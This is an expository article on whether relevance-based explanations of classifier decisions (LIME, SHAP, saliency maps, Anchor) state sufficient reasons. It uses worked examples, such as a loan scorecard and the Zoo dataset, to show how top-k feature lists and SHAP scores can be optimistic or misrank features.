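# Why relevance-based explanations can be optimistic: stated reasons that do not suffice for a classifier's decision

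## What a relevance explanation says and what readers infer from it

A classifier is a computer program that takes a description of a case and assigns the case to one of a fixed set of classes. A bank's classifier might take a loan application and return "approve" or "refuse". Each item in the description, such as income, debt or length of credit history, is a feature. The instance is the application whose outcome somebody wants explained. The feature space contains every combination of feature values that the classifier accepts, including combinations that no applicant has ever had. Four yes-or-no features give 16 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion.

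Many classifiers, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are too complex for a person to follow from input to output. Researchers have therefore built tools that explain one output at a time by pointing to a few features. An applicant might learn that the bank refused her a loan because of her high debt and short credit history. Another applicant with the same debt and credit history may still get the loan. Whether that second case counts against the explanation depends on whether "because" means that the two features were enough for the refusal or only that they contributed to it.

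### How the tools arrive at a reason

Most of these tools give each feature a relevance score, a number expressing its importance for one output. According to Sarpong and Commey (2026) in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, users ask which features mattered and by how much. The best-known tools use different methods to answer this question.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), needs only the instance and the ability to run the classifier. It makes thousands of copies of the instance, each with a random selection of parts removed, by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs the classifier on every copy and fits a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the parts, to the outputs. The fit gives more weight to copies closer to the original and allows at most K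 parts a nonzero weight. The result is a list of up to K parts, with positive weights for those that favour the class and negative weights for those that count against it. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a faithful list may not exist where the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the instance.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which gives every feature a signed number. The numbers add up to the difference between the actual output and the output one would expect without knowing any feature of the instance, such as the average risk score of past applicants. To compute them, SHAP fills in the instance's features one by one and records how much each one raises or lowers the expected output. These amounts depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders using the Shapley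 value, a formula from game theory.

A saliency map shows relevance scores for the pixels of an image as a heat map. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed these scores from an image, a class and a trained neural network. One backward pass through the network gives the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the class score would change if the pixel changed slightly. The size of that derivative is the pixel's relevance score. For a colour image, they used the largest value across the colour channels.

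Anchor, the tool introduced in *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), returns an if-then rule and no scores. It starts with an empty rule, which matches every input, and adds conditions taken from the instance one at a time. At each step it samples inputs that match the candidate rules and keeps the rules whose matches most often get the same output as the instance. A rule qualifies when, with high confidence, the share of its matches that get this output reaches a threshold, set at 95% in the paper. Among the qualifying rules, the tool selects the one that applies to the most inputs. On data from the Lending Club website, one rule predicted a bad loan whenever the applicant's FICO score, a common American credit rating, was 649 or lower.

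A stated reason includes only some of the scored features. LIME has a built-in limit, K, on how many to include. SHAP and saliency maps score every feature, so somebody has to sort the features by score and present the first k as the explanation, which is called a top-k list. Short lists are practical because nobody can take in hundreds of weights at once, as Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out in the LIME paper. But a bare list of names leaves out the sizes of the scores and all the lower-ranked features, however large the combined score of those features. The order also varies with the tool. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

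### Three meanings of "because"

"Refused because of high debt" can mean that high debt mattered more than the other features. It can mean that the bank would have approved the loan if the debt had not been high. Or it can mean that high debt is enough for a refusal, whatever else the application contains.

An invented scorecard shows how far apart these are. Suppose a lender gives applicants four risk points for a recent default, three for high debt, two for a short credit history and two for low savings, and refuses anyone with a total of four or more. Suppose also that one in twenty past applicants had a recent default, half had each of the other marks, and the marks occur independently. For a simple sum like this, a feature's SHAP score is its points multiplied by its distance from the average, so a recent default scores 3.8, high debt 1.5, a short history 1 and low savings 1. The table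 shows three refused applicants, each with a different stated reason.

| Applicant's marks | Total | Stated reason | Highest score? | Approved without it? | Enough for refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt, short history, low savings | 7 | High debt | Yes | No, 4 points remain | No, 3 points alone |
| High debt, short history | 5 | Short history | No, high debt scores more | Yes, 3 points remain | No, 2 points alone |
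| Recent default, high debt, short history | 9 | High debt and short history | No, the default scores more | No, 4 points remain | Yes, 5 points alone |

Each stated reason is true on exactly one reading. The first row shows a problem for top-k lists. High debt correctly ranks first, but paying it off would not have got this applicant the loan, and another applicant with high debt and an otherwise clean file would have been approved.

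Which reading people need depends on their purpose. The first is enough for a developer looking for a feature the model shouldn't use. Ribeiro and colleagues showed this with a deliberately bad classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible feature and 10 trusted the model. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the model. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs the second reading. Anyone who wants to carry the reason over to the next application needs the third.

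The papers that introduced these tools make different claims. Lundberg and Lee claimed the first reading, relative contribution, in saying that SHAP gives each feature an importance value for one prediction. They compared SHAP with people's sense of fair credit in two tests. In one, 30 people divided a sickness score between fever and cough. In the other, 52 people divided winnings among three men whose payout depended on the best individual result. SHAP matched the most common answers more closely than its rivals did, but this doesn't show whether the credited features suffice for the prediction. The LIME paper also claims relative contribution, but only near the instance being explained. One of its tests borrows the second reading, with a simulated user who distrusted a prediction if removing the suspect features changed the linear model's output. Simonyan and colleagues came closest to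 the second reading. They took a large derivative to mark the pixels that need to change least to affect the class score most, but the score can change without changing the class.

Only the Anchor paper claims the third reading, and it does so with a qualification. It calls its rules "sufficient", in quotation marks, and says that when a rule holds, the prediction is almost always the same. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) requires a guarantee. It separates attribution, which ranks features by relative importance, from feature selection, which answers a "why?" question by identifying features that guarantee the output as long as they keep their values, so on its terms a ranked list does not answer "why?".

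### How people use the explanations they get

An experiment in the Anchor paper bears on the third reading because participants had to apply explanations to new inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. In two tasks, classifiers used tables of personal data to predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year or whether a released prisoner is arrested again. The students browsed ten predictions without explanations, then saw one and later two explanations from either LIME or Anchor. Before the first explanation and after each round, they predicted the classifier's output on ten random test instances. They then did the other task with the other tool. Two other tasks used a system that answers questions about an image, with twenty questions before and after the explanations. The researchers told the students to answer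 only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

The table shows the percentage of given answers that were correct, followed by the percentage of instances on which the students gave an answer.

| Explanations seen | Income | Rearrest | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 / 79.6 | 83.1 / 63.5 | 61.5 / 39.8 | 68.4 / 30.8 |
| One from LIME | 68.3 / 89.2 | 98.1 / 55.4 | 57.5 / 71.5 | 76.3 / 54.2 |
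| One from Anchor | 100.0 / 43.1 | 97.8 / 24.6 | 93.0 / 31.9 | 98.9 / 27.3 |
| Two from LIME | 89.9 / 78.5 | 72.9 / 63.1 | – | – |
| Two from Anchor | 87.4 / 62.3 | 95.8 / 45.4 | – | – |

The clearest case is the first image, where one LIME explanation led the students to answer more than 70% of the questions, up from about 40%, while their accuracy slipped. They had become more confident but not better informed, as one would expect if they assumed that a few weighted words also determine the output in new cases. When shown a rule instead, they answered far less often and were nearly always right, presumably because a rule shows when it does not apply. They were also faster with rules, averaging 13 seconds per prediction on the income task after one rule, compared with 28.5 after one LIME explanation.

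Rules did not always do better than LIME explanations. On the rearrest task a single LIME explanation did as well as a rule, and on the income task two LIME explanations did slightly better than two rules. The sample was small and technically trained, and the experimenters were testing their own tool. The test instances also came from the same datasets as the rest of the experiment, so a rule that fails only on rare or unseen combinations of feature values would have scored almost perfectly. Good results in this experiment therefore show that rules help people with typical cases, but cannot establish that the named features are enough across the feature space.

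Newer studies with lay readers point the same way, though less directly. In a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 12 participants described rule-based explanations as useful and easy to understand, and 8 found feature-based ones helpful. One of them wrote that feature-based explanations "explain well the rationale behind accepting or rejecting the loan". This participant read a lot into a set of scores, and such comments measure how satisfied people felt, not whether they understood.

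Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied the errors people make when interpreting explanations. They trained a neural network on six features of real credit data, presented its output as a decision on raising a credit card limit, and interviewed nine people about three explanations of an applicant's result, one of them from SHAP. The participants generally read correctly what an explanation contained. When they wanted information it did not contain, they often made a plausible assumption without noticing. Further explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistake. In an online follow-up with 316 people, a chatbot that stated what the explanation could not support made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions. Treating a top-k list as a sufficient reason would be an error of this kind, but the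 2018 experiment tests it more directly.

Explanations of what would change the outcome can lead readers to the same inference. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old applicant with $4,000 in her account whom a bank advises to reapply with $14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and earns more. The explanation covers only a change in her balance with everything else fixed, but she takes it to mean that the higher balance is enough. For some classifiers she would be right, but she can't tell from the explanation whether the bank's is one of them. Günther and colleagues want the provider to state whether it is.

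*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) divides failures into those of the system and those that arise from users' own inferences. If a reader takes a SHAP ranking as a guarantee of the classifier's decision, the inference is the reader's own, even if it is predictable. Anchor's rules, however, are presented as almost guaranteeing the decision, so a reader who takes one as a guarantee is mostly relying on what was claimed.

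Ribeiro and colleagues foresaw that two rules with different predictions might match the same input, but thought it unlikely. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) tested this with four kinds of model on each dataset and found conflicting rules in every case. Wherever two such rules overlap, at least one of them gives the wrong output. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) give a small example in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*. Their classifier sorts animals into seven classes and labels a pitviper a reptile. Anchor explained that output with the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. The same dataset contains a toad, which also has none of these, and the classifier labels it an amphibian. The rule's conditions are true of the pitviper in that dataset, but they are not sufficient for the classifier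 to output "reptile".

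## Sufficient, optimistic and pessimistic explanations

We need a definition of "enough" to say exactly why Anchor's rule for the pitviper fails. Researchers who study explanations using logic have settled on one, and *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) gives its current form.

### Sufficient sets and counterexamples

Let F be the feature space, v the instance, and f(x) the class that the classifier assigns to an input x. A set S of features is a sufficient set for the output f(v) when

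for all x ∈ F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i ∈ S, then f(x) = f(v).

In other words, if the features in S keep the instance's values, the output stays the same whatever values the other features take. Whether S is sufficient depends on those values as well as on which features it contains. On the lender's scorecard, debt and credit history are sufficient to refuse an applicant with high debt and a short history. They are not sufficient to approve an applicant with low debt and a long history, because a recent default would change the decision to a refusal.

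A counterexample is an input that agrees with the instance on every feature in S but gets a different output. S is sufficient exactly when it has no counterexample, so refuting an explanation is much easier than confirming it, because one counterexample is enough. Confirming an explanation that names four of thirty yes-or-no features means ruling out counterexamples among all of the roughly 67 million combinations of the other 26. Trying a few thousand inputs may turn up a counterexample but can't prove that none exists, which is why researchers use solvers.

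Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, since fewer inputs then match it. A sufficient set can therefore contain any number of useless features. A minimal sufficient set contains none, because removing any feature allows a counterexample, an input that matches the remaining features but is classified differently. Testing the features one at a time is enough to establish minimality, since if a group of features could be removed together, any one of them could be removed alone.

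A minimal sufficient set need not be the smallest one. For the scorecard applicant with a recent default, high debt and a short history, the default alone is a minimal sufficient set, since its four points are enough for a refusal. High debt and short history form another, because they reach four points together but neither does alone. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call both sets subset-minimal and reserve "cardinally minimal" for a set with the fewest features, here the default alone. Below, "minimal" means subset-minimal.

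Izza and colleagues exclude classifiers that return the same class for every input. For such a classifier, the empty set satisfies the formula, and no feature of the instance would help explain its decision.

Papers use these terms differently. Bassan and colleagues call any set that satisfies the formula a sufficient reason, while others reserve that term for minimal sets. "Global" is more confusing, because the same set can be called global in one paper and local in another. Ignatiev and colleagues call a sufficient set for one animal a global explanation because it holds throughout the feature space. Bassan and colleagues call it local because it concerns one instance, and reserve "global" for a set of features that suffices for every instance.

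### Prime implicants and abduction

The idea comes from the theory of Boolean functions, which return yes or no. An implicant of such a function is a combination of conditions that guarantees a yes. It is prime if dropping any condition loses the guarantee. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) applied this to single decisions. Its prime-implicant explanation of a decision consists of the features that, once fixed, keep the decision the same however the other features change.

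*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) points out that a prime implicant is defined for the classifier as a whole. It explains a particular output only if its conditions are true of the instance. A recent default is a prime implicant of refusal on the scorecard, but it can't explain the refusal of somebody who never defaulted.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, arrived at the same sets through abduction, reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it. A formal abduction problem has a background theory, candidate hypotheses and an observation. A solution is a set of these hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the observation. Here the theory is the classifier, written as constraints, the hypotheses are the instance's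 feature values, and the observation is the classifier's output.

The consistency requirement is then always met, because the instance has those values and the classifier gives it that output. Only entailment is left to check, and that is the formula for a sufficient set. A solution that would no longer be sufficient if any value were removed is a prime implicant, which later papers call an abductive explanation, or AXp. The name can mislead, because a doctor who reasons abductively from symptoms to a disease is guessing, whereas here the hypotheses are known facts about the instance and they guarantee the output.

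The two groups computed the sets differently. Shih and colleagues first converted the whole classifier into a decision diagram, a compact flow chart that can be queried about any instance but may grow exponentially large. Ignatiev and colleagues represented the classifier as constraints and used a solver to compute an explanation for one instance at a time.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and realistic

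Ignatiev and colleagues used this standard in their 2019 paper on heuristic explanations to judge the output of LIME and Anchor, and sorted explanations into three kinds. *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (Ignatiev, 2020) renamed the three kinds.

| Name in 2019 | Name in 2020 | Are the named features sufficient? | Can a feature be dropped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Incorrect | No | Not tested |
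| Pessimistic | Redundant | Yes | Yes |
| Realistic | Correct | Yes | No |

An optimistic explanation has a counterexample, so a reader who relies on it will sometimes expect the wrong output. A pessimistic explanation never causes that mistake, but it leads the reader to treat an unnecessary condition as required and so apply the reason to too few cases. Optimism is the more serious fault for anyone who applies a reason to new cases.

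The newer names are blunter, and "incorrect" is not always fair. A LIME list may accurately show which features weighed most near the instance, which is all its inventors claimed, and still count as incorrect here. Ignatiev concedes that one can defend local explanations as meant only for the instance at hand, but questions how useful they then are to a human decision maker. The term "optimistic" has the advantage of conveying that an explanation fails as a guarantee without implying that anyone offered it as one.

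The 2019 paper describes pessimistic explanations as those with irrelevant conditions that can be dropped, and an insufficient explanation can have such conditions too. In the experiments, however, the researchers tested sufficiency first and looked for irrelevant conditions only in the explanations that passed. A flow chart in Ignatiev's 2020 paper shows the same order. Published counts of pessimistic explanations therefore miss every insufficient explanation that has irrelevant conditions, including Anchor's rule for the pitviper.

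### The Zoo classifier in full

The animals come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Zoo* (1990), a dataset of 101 animals with 16 features and seven classes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a classifier on it with XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees and adds up their scores. To keep the example readable, they allowed one tree per class and one question per tree. The classifier picks the class with the highest score.

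| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no | Pitviper | Toad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | −0.0550 | −0.0550 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
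| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

Ignatiev's 2020 paper and its poster both give 0.3115 for milk. Either value would be the highest in the table, so the difference doesn't change any output.

The classifier labels the pitviper a reptile because its reptile score, 0.0290, is its only positive score. The toad differs from the pitviper on two of the seven questions, since it has no tail and no venom. These differences raise the amphibian score to 0.0079 and lower the reptile score to −0.0445, so the classifier labels the toad an amphibian.

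Two of the four conditions in Anchor's rule, no hair and no teeth, cannot affect the output for any animal, because no tree checks for them. The other two, no milk and no fins, keep the mammal and fish scores low but leave five of the trees' checks undetermined. The rule therefore also fits animals much less like reptiles than the toad. *Zoo Animal Classification* (Crowe, 2022), a student project, prints part of the dataset, including a wren and a worm that meet all four conditions. The wren scores 0.2853 as a bird and the worm 0.1088 as an invertebrate. Ignatiev mentions finding many similar cases.

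The rule has useless conditions and is insufficient. Removing hair and teeth would not make it sufficient, because the shorter rule would match all the same animals and more. Since the test for sufficiency comes first, the rule counts as optimistic.

The published example contains an error, because the 2019 paper lists the pitviper as toothless in one place and toothed in another. Crowe's table lists it as toothed. The error doesn't change the conclusion. If the rule read "toothed", the dataset's ordinary frog, which has teeth but no tail or venom, would meet it. The frog gets the same seven scores as the toad, so it would also be a counterexample.

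Every sufficient set for the pitviper has to include five features: no feathers, not six-legged, no fins, a backbone and no milk. The pitviper's reptile score is at most 0.0290, and leaving any of these features open allows a higher score for another class. For example, an explanation that leaves feathers open allows an input with feathers, which scores 0.2853 as a bird. Leaving open the number of legs allows a score of 0.1842, fins 0.1946, the backbone 0.1088 and milk 0.3615.

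With those five fixed, the bird, bug, fish, invertebrate and mammal scores are all at most −0.0537. The reptile score is always at least −0.0445, so only amphibian could score higher than reptile.

| Tail | Venomous | Amphibian score | Reptile score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | −0.0547 | 0.0290 | Reptile |
| Yes | No | −0.0547 | −0.0445 | Reptile |
| No | Yes | 0.0079 | 0.0290 | Reptile |
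| No | No | 0.0079 | −0.0445 | Amphibian |

The five features alone are not sufficient, because the classifier labels an animal with these features but no tail or venom as an amphibian. Adding either the tail or the venom makes them sufficient, so the pitviper has exactly two minimal sufficient sets, each with six features. Ignatiev and colleagues give only the set with the tail, but the set with the venom follows from their scores. They also write "no legs" where this classifier checks only for six legs.

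The bear example in the same paper illustrates all three kinds of explanation. The classifier labels the bear a mammal, and "it gives milk" is a realistic explanation, since 0.3615 is higher than any score another class can reach. "It has hair and gives milk" is pessimistic. "It has hair" is optimistic, because the wasp in Crowe's table has hair and six legs and scores highest as a bug.

### Cases that strain the definition

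The complete instance is always a sufficient set, because the only input that matches it in every feature is the instance itself. The explanation "This is a reptile because it is exactly this animal" is therefore true but uninformative. Requiring the set to be minimal usually removes most of the features, but does not guarantee a short explanation.

For example, if the toad's explanation leaves the tail open, an input with a tail scores only −0.0547 as an amphibian and loses to reptile. If it leaves the venom open, reptile can reach 0.0290 and beat 0.0079. Leaving any of the other five questions open also allows a rival score above 0.0079. The toad's only minimal sufficient set therefore contains all seven features that the classifier uses. A tool limited to six features can't give a sufficient explanation of this output, because none has fewer than seven. Larger classifiers can behave the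 same way. If a classifier reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, a sufficient explanation needs every feature for every instance.

Bassan and colleagues report the common criticism that strict sufficiency can make explanations too large or uninformative. Many researchers have responded by accepting sets that preserve the output with a stated probability. This shortens explanations but gives up the guarantee. For the toad, the explanation is long because of how the classifier works, and a shorter list would be easier to read but would leave out something that can change the answer.

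Many outputs have several minimal sufficient sets. Ignatiev and colleagues' 2018 paper gives the example of a classifier that takes two whole numbers and returns 1 if at least one of them is positive. For the input 3 and 2, either number alone suffices for the output of 1. "Because the first number is 3" is a realistic explanation, although changing the 3 to −5 would leave the output at 1. Even a minimal sufficient set may therefore not show what would have changed the output.

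Shih and colleagues give a more realistic example, a classifier that admits students whose estimated chance of admission is at least 50%. It uses four yes-or-no features: work experience, first-time application, a passed entrance exam and a good grade average. For a student with all four, they name work experience and good grades as the reason, because those two give a probability of 0.9057 even when the other two features are negative. Their table of decisions contains two other minimal sufficient sets for this student, and no feature belongs to all three sets. First-time application and the passed exam are sufficient when combined with either work experience, which gives 0.5642 even without good grades, or good grades, which give 0.6105 even without work experience.

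The number of minimal sufficient sets can grow very quickly. If a lender counted twenty equal marks and refused everybody with ten or more, an applicant with all twenty would have 184,756 such sets, one for each choice of ten marks. Nobody could read them all, so the applicant sees one, and which one may depend on arbitrary details of the procedure, such as the order in which it tries to drop features. For the pitviper, a procedure that drops features one at a time keeps the tail if it tries to drop the venom first, and keeps the venom if it tries to drop the tail first.

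The choice of explanation can also be deliberate. For the scorecard applicant with high debt, a short history and low savings, any two of these factors are enough for a refusal. The lender could tell her "short history and low savings" and never mention the debt, which lowered her score the most. That explanation would still be realistic. Requiring sufficiency and minimality prevents false guarantees and unnecessary reasons, but not selective disclosure.

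Some sufficient sets would strike almost anybody as no reason at all. A zoologist would expect an explanation of why the pitviper is a reptile to include scales, but the set with the tail includes nothing that raises the reptile score. The reptile tree checks only for venom, which this set leaves open, so the guarantee has to hold even when the reptile score is −0.0445. Reptile still wins at that score because every other class scores lower. Each of the six conditions rules out one other class, so the explanation is in effect that the animal is a reptile because it is nothing else.

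Crowe's table contains two frogs, neither with a tail, and one of them is venomous. The venomous frog has all six features in the set that includes venom, so this classifier labels it a reptile, with a score of 0.0290 against 0.0079 for amphibian. The dataset lists it as an amphibian, so the classifier is wrong, but the explanation is still "correct" in Ignatiev's sense, which only means that it is faithful to the classifier.

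That faithfulness is useful to someone checking a model. If a sufficient set looks absurd, the fault is in the classifier, whereas if an optimistic explanation looks absurd, the fault may be in either the classifier or the tool that produced the explanation.

But a reason can be faithful without being useful. If a classifier had memorised the class of every animal by name, the name "pitviper" alone would be a minimal sufficient set, and the explanation "it is a reptile because it is called pitviper" would be realistic. In the Zoo dataset, that explanation would apply only to the pitviper, which the reader already knew about.

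## How an importance score can miss the deciding feature

A feature's value is sufficient for a decision if every input that shares it gets the same output. A SHAP score is an average over inputs, so changes in individual outputs can cancel out. A feature can therefore determine the output on its own and still score zero.

### How SHAP computes a score

The Shapley value divides a payout among players who earned it together. It starts from a characteristic function w, which states how much each possible group of players would earn. If N is the set of all n players, the share of player i is

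score(i) = the sum, over all sets S ⊆ N∖{i}, of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S) ].

The first bracket is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The second is the amount that i adds by joining S. With two players, arriving first and arriving second each have weight 1/2. With three players, the weights are 1/3 for arriving first, 1/6 for arriving second, after a particular player, and 1/3 for arriving last.

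In SHAP the players are the features, and the characteristic function is the expected output when the features in S have the instance's values:

w(S) = E[ f(x) | xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ S ].

The Shapley formula works with any characteristic function, and the scores depend on which one is used. Létoffé and colleagues attribute SHAP's failures to its choice of characteristic function and keep the formula. The expected output depends on how likely each input is, and the examples below treat all inputs as equally likely unless otherwise noted.

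### A deciding feature with a score of zero

The simplest example from Létoffé and colleagues is a model that takes two yes-or-no features and returns a number instead of a class. The instance being explained is (1,1), for which the model returns 1.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

The definition of a sufficient set is the same, except that "same number" replaces "same class". Feature 1 alone is sufficient, because the output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. It is the only minimal sufficient set.

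Computing the SHAP scores requires four expected outputs. With nothing fixed, the expected output is the average of all four outputs, 3/4. Fixing feature 1 gives 1, fixing feature 2 gives 5/4, and fixing both gives 1. The table shows how the expected output changes as the features are fixed in each of the two orders.

| Order | Effect of fixing feature 1 | Effect of fixing feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
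| Feature 1 first | from 3/4 to 1, or +1/4 | from 1 to 1, or 0 |
| Feature 2 first | from 5/4 to 1, or −1/4 | from 3/4 to 5/4, or +1/2 |
| Average (SHAP score) | 0 | +1/4 |

Feature 1 changes the expected output in both orders, but the two changes cancel, so feature 2 gets all the credit. A one-feature explanation would therefore give feature 2 as the reason the output is 1. That explanation is optimistic, because the input (0,1) has the same value for feature 2 but an output of 3/2.

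If the two features are independent, feature 1 scores zero only when feature 2 equals 1 in exactly half of all inputs. But the scores rank the features wrongly in a much wider range of cases, because feature 2 has the larger absolute score whenever it equals 1 in fewer than three quarters of inputs, however often feature 1 equals 1. None of these probabilities affects sufficiency, which depends only on which inputs are possible.

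A longer list of features does not always help. Létoffé and colleagues also describe a decision tree with three features, the third of which can be 0, 1 or 2. The output is again 1 whenever feature 1 is 1, and the instance is (1,1,2). The SHAP scores are 0 for feature 1, 0.083 for feature 2 and −0.5 for feature 3, so the top two are features 2 and 3. Only two inputs share the instance's values for those features, and their average output is 1/2. The instance has an output of 1, so the other input, (0,1,2), must have an output of 0. The top-two list is therefore still optimistic, although feature 1 alone would have been enough to guarantee the output.

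### Which features are relevant to an output

To say in general when a score misleads, researchers need a standard that doesn't come from SHAP, and they use logical relevance. A feature is logically relevant to an output if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set for that instance. Otherwise it is irrelevant and never needed to guarantee the output.

An irrelevant feature is also unnecessary for changing the output. A minimal change set is a set of features whose alteration can change the output, but not if any feature is left out of the set. A feature is relevant exactly when it appears in at least one minimal change set, so an irrelevant feature appears in none. Relevance always concerns one instance, and a feature that is irrelevant to one output may be essential to another.

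Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give an example with three yes-or-no features. Feature 1 is a switch: the classifier returns the value of feature 2 when the switch is 1, and the value of feature 3 when it is 0. For the instance (1,1,1), the output is 1, and the minimal sufficient sets are {1,2} and {2,3}. All three features are therefore relevant, but feature 2 scores 3/8, feature 3 scores 1/8, and the switch scores 0. The switch scores 0 because fixing it raises the expected output when only feature 2 is known and lowers it by the same amount when only feature 3 is known.

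The top-two list for this instance, features 2 and 3, is nevertheless a realistic explanation, so a zero score for a relevant feature does not prove that a list is optimistic. A list is optimistic only if the features it names do not determine the classifier's output.

The opposite error, a high score for an irrelevant feature, can do more damage. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives the example of a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. The tree returns 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. In the instance being explained, every feature is 0 and the output is 0. Features 2, 3 and 4 form the only minimal sufficient set, because the output stays at 0 as long as all three are 0, whatever the value of feature 1. Yet feature 1 scores 0.1719, while the other three score −0.1198 each.

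Because feature 1 ranks first by size, every list of one, two or three features includes it and leaves out at least one of the others. Changing an omitted feature to 1 changes the output, so these lists are all optimistic. The complete list is pessimistic because it includes feature 1.

The scores come out this way because fixing a feature contributes to its SHAP score only while the output is still undecided. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that once a set of features is sufficient, adding another does not change the expected output. Feature 1 gets its score from earlier steps. Before any feature is fixed, 3 of the 16 inputs have an output of 1, and fixing feature 1 at 0 doubles that share to 3 in 8. This fact about the classifier may interest its developer, but it concerns what would happen if the other features had different values. Marques-Silva and Huang suggest excluding some of the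 sets from the Shapley sum when the aim is to explain an output.

### How far the problem extends

These small models were designed or sought out because SHAP fails on them. They show that the failure is possible, but a defender of SHAP can reasonably ask whether it happens elsewhere.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that these failures also occur with many features. For every number of yes-or-no features from four up, there is a classifier and an instance for which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. The four-feature tree belongs to this family. For every odd number from three up, there is a case in which a relevant feature scores exactly zero. To prove this second result, they generalise the switch. They take two copies of any classifier, give each its own features, and add one feature that selects which copy to use.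 If both copies receive the same values, the effects of the switch cancel and its score is zero.

These proofs give little information about how common such classifiers are. For five features, the paper's lower bound guarantees that at least 14 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible classifiers have a relevant feature that scores zero. The authors call their bounds fairly loose.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 four-feature classifiers that do not always return the same class.

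| What happens for at least one instance | Share of classifiers |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.90% |

A classifier appears in these figures if even one of its 16 instances shows the problem. The problems are rarer among individual instances. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at most about 10% of the roughly one million instances and has the largest score in about 0.16%. Most of these classifiers are also arbitrary tables of zeros and ones that nobody would train.

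In the 2023 study of trained models, Huang and Marques-Silva trained a decision tree on each of six public benchmark datasets with binary features and classes. They computed exact Shapley values and logical relevance for every possible input, 3,200 in all. For datasets with six features, the last column of the table counts cases in which the top two features were both irrelevant. For the others, it counts cases in which at least two of the top three were.

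| Dataset | Features | Instances where an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | Instances where most top features are irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 6 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| mux6 | 6 | 59.4% | 0% |
| 3of9 | 9 | 56.6% | 1.2% |
| xd6 | 9 | 56.3% | 25.8% |
| mof3710 | 10 | 3.1% | 0% |
| par5+5 | 10 | 32.3% | 0% |

Altogether, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 995 instances, or 31%. In one xd6 instance, irrelevant features ranked second and third, ahead of six relevant ones. No relevant feature scored exactly zero in any of the six models, which is consistent with the idea that exact cancellation happens only by coincidence.

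So this misranking is common in trained models, at least of this kind. But these datasets are standard test problems based on logical rules, not records of patients or borrowers, and the study gave every combination of values the same probability. Its percentages also measure only ranking errors. Finding the share of optimistic explanations would require testing each list for sufficiency.

The same study found a second source of error. Computing exact Shapley values is usually too slow, so the SHAP tool estimates them. Its estimates ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 3.5% of the instances, and for more than 70% they put over four pairs of features in the wrong order.

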